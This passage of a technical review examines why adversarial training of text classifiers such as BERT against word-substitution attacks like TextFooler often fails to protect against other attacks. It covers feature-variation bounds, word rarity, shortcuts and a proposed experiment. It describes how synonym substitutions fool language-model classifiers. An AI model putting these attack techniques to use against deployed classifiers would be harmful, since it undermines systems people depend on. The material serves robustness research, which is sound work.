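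Poor sampling can't explain everything. If it did, training should work best on short texts, but A2T training protected IMDB reviews from TextFooler much better than it protected the single sentences of MR. The weaker protection on MR more likely comes from words and edits outside A2T's limits. But words missing from the defender's synonym list can't be the whole explanation either, because TextFooler still did most of its damage when Li and colleagues gave the defender the attacker's own list.

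### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A classifier can label every altered training text correctly while relying on words that have nothing to do with the label. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* illustrates this with a classifier that relies on the neutral word "cinema". When an attacker replaces "dull" with "pesky" in a negative review that also contains "cinema", the classifier labels the review positive because of that word.

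If such shortcuts are common, training could raise accuracy under attack without making the classifier rely on the same words before and after a substitution. Chen and Ji tested this by estimating how much each word contributed to BERT's prediction. They then measured the overlap between the five most important words in the original text and the top five in the altered text, counting synonyms as the same word. On AG News, adversarial training on TextFooler raised accuracy under that attack from 11.8% to 30.7%, but the overlap fell from 48% to 40%. On IMDB, accuracy also rose, while the overlap fell from 33% to 25%. With FLAT, their own method, both accuracy and overlap rose on both datasets.

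The other networks don't follow this pattern. On IMDB, ordinary adversarial training increased the overlap for DeBERTa, the recurrent network and the convolutional network. Chen and Ji didn't test whether a larger overlap predicts better protection against held-out attacks when accuracy under the training attack is the same. FLAT improved overlap, accuracy under the training attack and protection against held-out attacks, so we can't tell from its results which improvement caused which.

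Howe and colleagues' results may be better evidence that classifiers learn shortcuts. Their large classifiers withstood adversarial strings at the end of a text but not reliably at the start, although the attack chose tokens from the same vocabulary in both places. A learned rule such as "discount strange text near the end" would explain this more easily than training on too few words would.

### Features that move too far

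Dai and colleagues offer a more general explanation, expressed as a bound on how much the risk can rise. They divide a classifier $f$ into two parts. The feature extractor $h$ turns a text $x$ into a list of numbers, called features. The top-level classifier $g$ turns the features into a score for each label, so $f(x) = g(h(x))$.

The bound uses two limits on sensitivity. If the features move by a distance of 1, $g$ changes the scores by at most $\sigma$. If the scores move by a distance of 1, the loss $\ell$ changes by at most $\rho$. The remaining quantity is the variation of the features under a threat model $N$:

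$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \| h(x_1) - h(x_2) \|.$$

For each text, this takes the two permitted versions whose features are furthest apart. It then averages that distance over all texts.

Now take one text $x$ with the correct label $y$. Let $x_T$ be the most damaging version in $T(x)$ and $x_S$ the most damaging version in $S(x)$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell(f(x_T), y) - \ell(f(x_S), y) &\le \rho\, \|f(x_T) - f(x_S)\| \\
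&\le \rho\sigma\, \|h(x_T) - h(x_S)\| \\
&\le \rho\sigma \max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|.
\end{aligned}$$

The first two steps apply the sensitivity limits. The third assumes that the attacker can produce everything in $S(x)$, so that $x_T$ and $x_S$ both lie in $T(x)$ and can't be further apart than the two most distant texts there. Averaging over texts gives

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\sigma V(h, T).$$

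In the word-score example, the only feature is the total score, and the classifier uses it directly, so $\sigma = 1$. The hinge loss rises by at most 1 when the score falls by 1, so $\rho = 1$. Under $S$, the review scores 1.8 or 1.7, a variation of 0.1. Under $T$, the review can also score −0.4, when "wondrous" is substituted, so the variation is $1.8 - (-0.4) = 2.2$. The bound therefore allows the loss to rise by up to 2.2, and the actual rise is 1.4.

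The most damaging version under $S$ scores 1.7 rather than 1.8, which accounts for 0.1 of the 0.8 difference. The other 0.7 is the fall in score from 1.7 to 1, over which the hinge loss stays at zero.

The bound can be much looser than this. Suppose the review also contained "brilliant", with a score of 1.5. "Wondrous" would still lower the total by 2.2, from 3.3 to 1.1, but the loss would not rise. An unforeseen attack can therefore change the features a lot and still fail because other words support the right answer.

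Dai and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, which depends on how far the attacker's texts can be, in feature space, from their nearest neighbours in $S(x)$. Only the largest of these distances matters. In the example, the text with "wondrous" is 2.1 from its nearest neighbour, so the loss can rise by at most 2.1. If the attacker's only new word were "terrific", the new text would score 2.1, which is 0.3 from the original, and the loss could rise by at most 0.3. By this bound, an unlisted word is dangerous only if the network represents it very differently from the listed ones.

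The tighter bound is zero when $S$ and $T$ are the same, whereas the first bound usually isn't. The proof of the tighter bound also works when the attacker can't produce everything in $S$. That makes this bound more useful for text, where synonym lists usually overlap only in part.

### Can the developer predict the variation?

A developer who doesn't know the attacker's words can measure $V(h,S)$ but not $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues connect the two with an expansion function $s$, which must satisfy

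$$V(h, T) \le s\big(V(h, S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor that the network could learn. The function must never decrease, $s(v)$ must be at least $v$, and $s(v)$ must approach $s(0) = 0$ as $v$ approaches zero. If such a function exists, the rise in risk is at most $\rho\sigma\, s(V(h,S))$, so reducing the variation under $S$ lowers a limit on the damage that the attacker can do.

An expansion function may not exist when the attack uses a new synonym. If the classifier in the example gave "marvelous" the same score as "fantastic", the variation under $S$ would be zero. "Wondrous" could still score −0.2, so the variation under $T$ would be 2.2. The expansion function would then need $s(0)$ to be at least 2.2, but $s(0)$ is 0 by definition. Dai and colleagues prove the extreme case, in which $S$ contains only the original text. Every feature extractor then has zero variation under $S$,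 so the developer can't use that value to infer anything about the variation under $T$.

For a classifier that adds up word scores, protection should carry over better to an attacker who changes more words using the defender's synonyms than to one who uses new synonyms. Suppose training allows $R$ changes and the attacker makes $2R$. The $2R$ most effective changes can move the score at most twice as far as the $R$ most effective, so $s(v) = 2v$ is a valid expansion function. In a real network, however, words interact, so this argument can fail. Two changes might flip an answer together even though neither has any effect alone.

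Embedding-space training has a similar advantage in theory. Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for linear feature extractors when $S$ and $T$ are balls of different sizes. They assume a limit $B$ on how much more the extractor stretches one direction than another. If the attacker's ball has twice the radius of the training ball and $B$ is 3, then $s(v) = 6v$ works. A ball extends in every direction, including towards words that no substitution list contains, so a linear extractor that is stable inside a small ball can't become wildly unstable just outside it. Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result holds for neural networks.

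They did find a roughly similar pattern in image classifiers. They measured variation in 315 snapshots taken while training 15 networks and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope could serve as an upper limit on the target variation. But the losses predicted from this line were often far too high. When the attacker could make pixel changes twice as large as in training, one classifier had a predicted loss of 12.85 and a measured loss of 2.44. In two of twelve comparisons, the measured loss was higher than the prediction, so a line fitted to past classifiers does not guarantee an upper limit on the loss.

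### Training for stable features

Variation regularisation adds the variation under $S$ to the usual adversarial loss:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell(f(x'), y_i) + \lambda \max_{x', x'' \in S(x_i)} \|h(x') - h(x'')\| \Big].$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the two most distant versions of an image, the developer starts from two random points in $S(x_i)$ and moves both with gradient steps that push their features apart. This method compares any two permitted images, unlike methods that compare an attacked image with the original, and it doesn't use the label.

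Dai and colleagues measured the gains on images, apart from an experiment with linear models on artificial data. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They trained one network against pixel changes of limited total size and another against changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 per pixel. In the last four rows, the attacker could choose between the training attack and the added options.

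| Attacker's options | Total-size training | With regularisation | Per-pixel training | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.5% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| Training attack | 66.7% | 67.4% | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| Or up to 12 steps per pixel | 6.4% | 13.4% | 28.1% | 33.7% |
| Or warping | 0.8% | 34.4% | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Or recolouring | 66.5% | 67.3% | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| All of these, plus a larger total size | 0.3% | 11.8% | 2.5% | 12.6% |

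Accuracy under the training attack hardly changed, while accuracy under some unforeseen attacks rose sharply. This supports the explanation based on unstable features, because two classifiers can look equally robust to the training attack but differ greatly in how well that robustness carries over to other attacks. The penalty also slowed training and lowered accuracy on unaltered images, by almost 10 points for the second network.

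There seems to be no published test of variation regularisation on word substitutions. The closest method for text is the growth bound matrix $M$ from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*. If a substitution can move input coordinate $j$ by at most $\delta_j$, two altered texts can differ by at most $2\delta_j$ in that coordinate, so output $i$ can vary by at most $2\sum_j M_{ij}\delta_j$. Making the entries of $M$ smaller therefore limits variation for every synonym list at once, including the attacker's. However, this method penalises sensitivity to all inputs, even meaningless ones, whereas variation regularisation penalises only variation under permitted changes, so success with one doesn't establish that the other would work.

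SemRoDe pulls the vectors of clean and attacked texts together, and its protection carried over almost completely between synonym sources. The unstable-features explanation predicts this result, though inflated confidence could also have produced it.

A test on text would also have to account for the scale of the classifier's scores, because dividing them all by ten cuts their variation to a tenth while the same texts still fool the classifier. In one of Dai and colleagues' comparisons, regularisation lowered the variation from 4.90 to 0.98 but raised the loss under the training attack from 0.93 to 1.26. Smaller scores may explain part of that fall, but they can't explain the gains in accuracy unless they also made the attacks fail. Experimenters should therefore measure variation relative to the margin by which the correct label usually outscores the others, and recalibrate the classifier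 before attacking it.

### Why transfer sometimes succeeds

Most word-substitution attacks replace common words with rarer ones, so training on one may give some protection against others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this pattern in *Less is More* by running six attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and PSO, on IMDB and AG News against a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT. The six attacks draw on three synonym sources and use several kinds of search.

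They measured how common a text's word sequences are in the training data. If $g_i$ is the sequence of $n$ words that starts at position $i$, and $\phi(g_i)$ is the number of times it appears in the training set, the average for a text with $m$ such sequences is

$$\Phi_n(x) = \frac{\phi(g_1) + \phi(g_2) + \dots + \phi(g_m)}{m}.$$

The table shows how this average changed when an attack succeeded.

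| Length of sequence | Rarer after the attack | Unchanged | More common |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Two words | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| Three words | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% |
| Four words | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% |

Counts of adjacent word pairs can expose some substitutions that counts of single words do not. In one review, an attack replaced "impressed" with "stunning" in "will be impressed by this tired retread". "Stunning" appears 22 times in the training set and "impressed" only 6, but neither "be stunning" nor "stunning by" appears there.

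These percentages lack a baseline because Lu and colleagues don't report how often random synonyms also produce rarer word pairs. Almost any replacement will, even if nobody is trying to fool a classifier, because people choose words that go together. Lu and colleagues did use random substitutions to make one rarer and one more common version of each IMDB test review. Ordinary classifiers did about as well on the more common versions as on the originals but worse on the rarer ones, so rarity seems to cause errors even without an attacker.

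Next, Lu and colleagues trained classifiers on rare sequences. They started from the convex-hull method that DNE uses, in which each training example is a blend of permitted synonyms. This method normally shifts the blend in the direction that raises the loss. They instead shifted it towards synonyms that make the text's words or word pairs rarer, without using the loss. They added the blends to the frequency counts during training, so a rare synonym gradually became less rare and the training moved on to others.

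The table shows accuracy under attack, averaged over the three networks and three attacks (TextFooler, PWWS and LocalSearch). In its original form, LocalSearch takes its substitute words from HowNet.

| Training | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.7% | 59.1% |
| Blends that raise the loss | 68.2% | 86.1% |
| Blends with rarer words | 67.8% | 84.4% |
| Blends with rarer word pairs | 69.3% | 85.5% |

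Choosing rare pairs worked about as well as choosing the most harmful blends. It also lowered clean accuracy less on IMDB, where the convolutional network scored 87.6%, compared with 83.8% for the loss-based method. The two methods may work in much the same way, since Lu and colleagues found that the loss-based blends also made rare sequences more frequent in training.

Part of the benefit may come from the hull itself, because any method that trains on many blends of synonyms covers much of the defender's list. A comparison with randomly chosen blends would show how much rarity adds. In a separate test with ordinary augmentation, selecting for rare word pairs worked better than selecting for rare sequences of three or four words. Almost any substitution makes a longer sequence rarer, so selecting for rare ones is close to choosing at random. This suggests that rarity helps. But Lu and colleagues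 gave all the defences the same substitution set and report no test with words from outside it.

Word rarity could explain why training on one attack often gives only partial protection against another. A classifier has seen few examples of a rare word, such as "wondrous", so its score for that word is unreliable. Adversarial training adds correctly labeled examples containing many rare words, and another attack may choose some of the same words. The classifier may also learn to give unfamiliar words less weight. But rare words that were not used in this training keep their unreliable scores.

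In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, training on inserted characters protected against other visible edits almost as well as training on every edit did. Inserting, deleting and swapping letters all break a familiar keyword into unfamiliar pieces, so learning to handle one edit could help with the others.

A classifier can also become more robust to held-out attacks without becoming more robust to the attack it trained on. Raina and colleagues added high-temperature training to training on DeepWordBug's misspellings, which raised accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9% under TextFooler and from 26.1% to 31.4% under PWWS. Accuracy under DeepWordBug went from 37.4% to 36.4%, a change well within the variation between runs. High-temperature training widens the gaps between the classifier's scores, so it may provide general protection that training on misspellings doesn't.

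### People choose more common words

Automated attacks tend to use rare words more than human attackers do. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) analysed 170 IMDB reviews that 43 crowdworkers had altered to try to fool a RoBERTa classifier. They compared these with four automated attacks on the same reviews and kept only altered texts that independent raters judged to have the original sentiment.

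| Attacker | Mean fall in log word frequency | Replaced word was more common by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Genetic attack | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| BAE | 2.0 | 7 |
| PSO | 2.4 | 11 |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 12 |

The last column is the average logarithm converted to a ratio, so individual words can differ greatly from it. People also chose substitutes closer in meaning than those from any automated attack except the genetic one. People needed about 11 queries per review, while PSO needed about 140,000 per success.

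A defence that makes rare words less harmful should therefore help less against human attackers. The same applies to detectors such as the one in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), which replaces rare words in a text with more common words of similar meaning and checks how much the classifier's prediction changes. An automated attack designed with either defence in mind could also use only common substitutes. Nobody in these studies trained a classifier on automated attacks and then asked people to attack it, so it is unknown how much less such training would help against people.

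### Separating the explanations

Robustness can fail to carry over even when the new attack's search is no stronger. A2T and A2T-MLM use the same search but different replacement words, and protection transferred poorly between them. Li and colleagues also found that attacks can succeed even when the defense uses the attacker's own synonym list.

The failure is much harder to explain when the attack draws its synonyms from a new source. The new words are missing from training, but they may also be rarer, fit the sentence less well and change the network's features more. Comparing A2T with TextFooler doesn't isolate the cause either, because the two attacks differ in nearly all their constraints.

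A cleaner experiment would start with a synonym list that people have checked and randomly split each word's synonyms into two halves, A and B, so that the halves have about the same quality and rarity. The attack used in training would take synonyms only from A, choose them with a greedy search, and change at most two words per sentence. Each test would change just one of these three settings.

| Test attack | What changes | What a large drop in accuracy would suggest |
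|---|---|---|
| Half A, every permitted text checked | Search | Training missed harmful combinations of words it was allowed to use |
| Half A, greedy search, four changes | Number of changed words | Small effects add up, or words interact |
| Half B, greedy search, two changes | Synonyms | The classifier never learned to handle the new words |
| WordNet synonyms, greedy search, two changes | Synonym source | Compared with half B, differences in rarity or quality also matter |

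Checking every permitted text is practical for short sentences with a few synonyms per word. For the tests that use greedy search, the experimenter would also raise the query limit until accuracy stopped falling, to avoid mistaking an unfinished search for robustness.

To look for shortcuts, the experimenter could examine failures on half A that involve a single substitution. If training replaced "fantastic" with "marvelous" hundreds of times and the same swap still changes the classifier's answer in new reviews, lack of exposure to the word can't explain the failure. The experimenter could then check whether the classifier relies on some neutral word in those reviews.

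Testing the unstable-features explanation requires training several classifiers on half A with different values of $\lambda$. This would also provide the missing trial of variation regularisation on text. None of the classifiers would train on half B, so their coverage of it would be the same. If they are equally accurate under half A, and those whose features move least under half B also lose the least accuracy, then feature stability matters beyond coverage. Dividing half B into common and rare words would similarly test the effect of rarity.

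Each condition needs an ordinarily trained classifier for comparison and several random seeds, since the seed alone changes which texts fool a classifier. People should also check the labels of the altered texts that fool the classifier, because even approved synonyms can change a sentence's meaning when several appear together.
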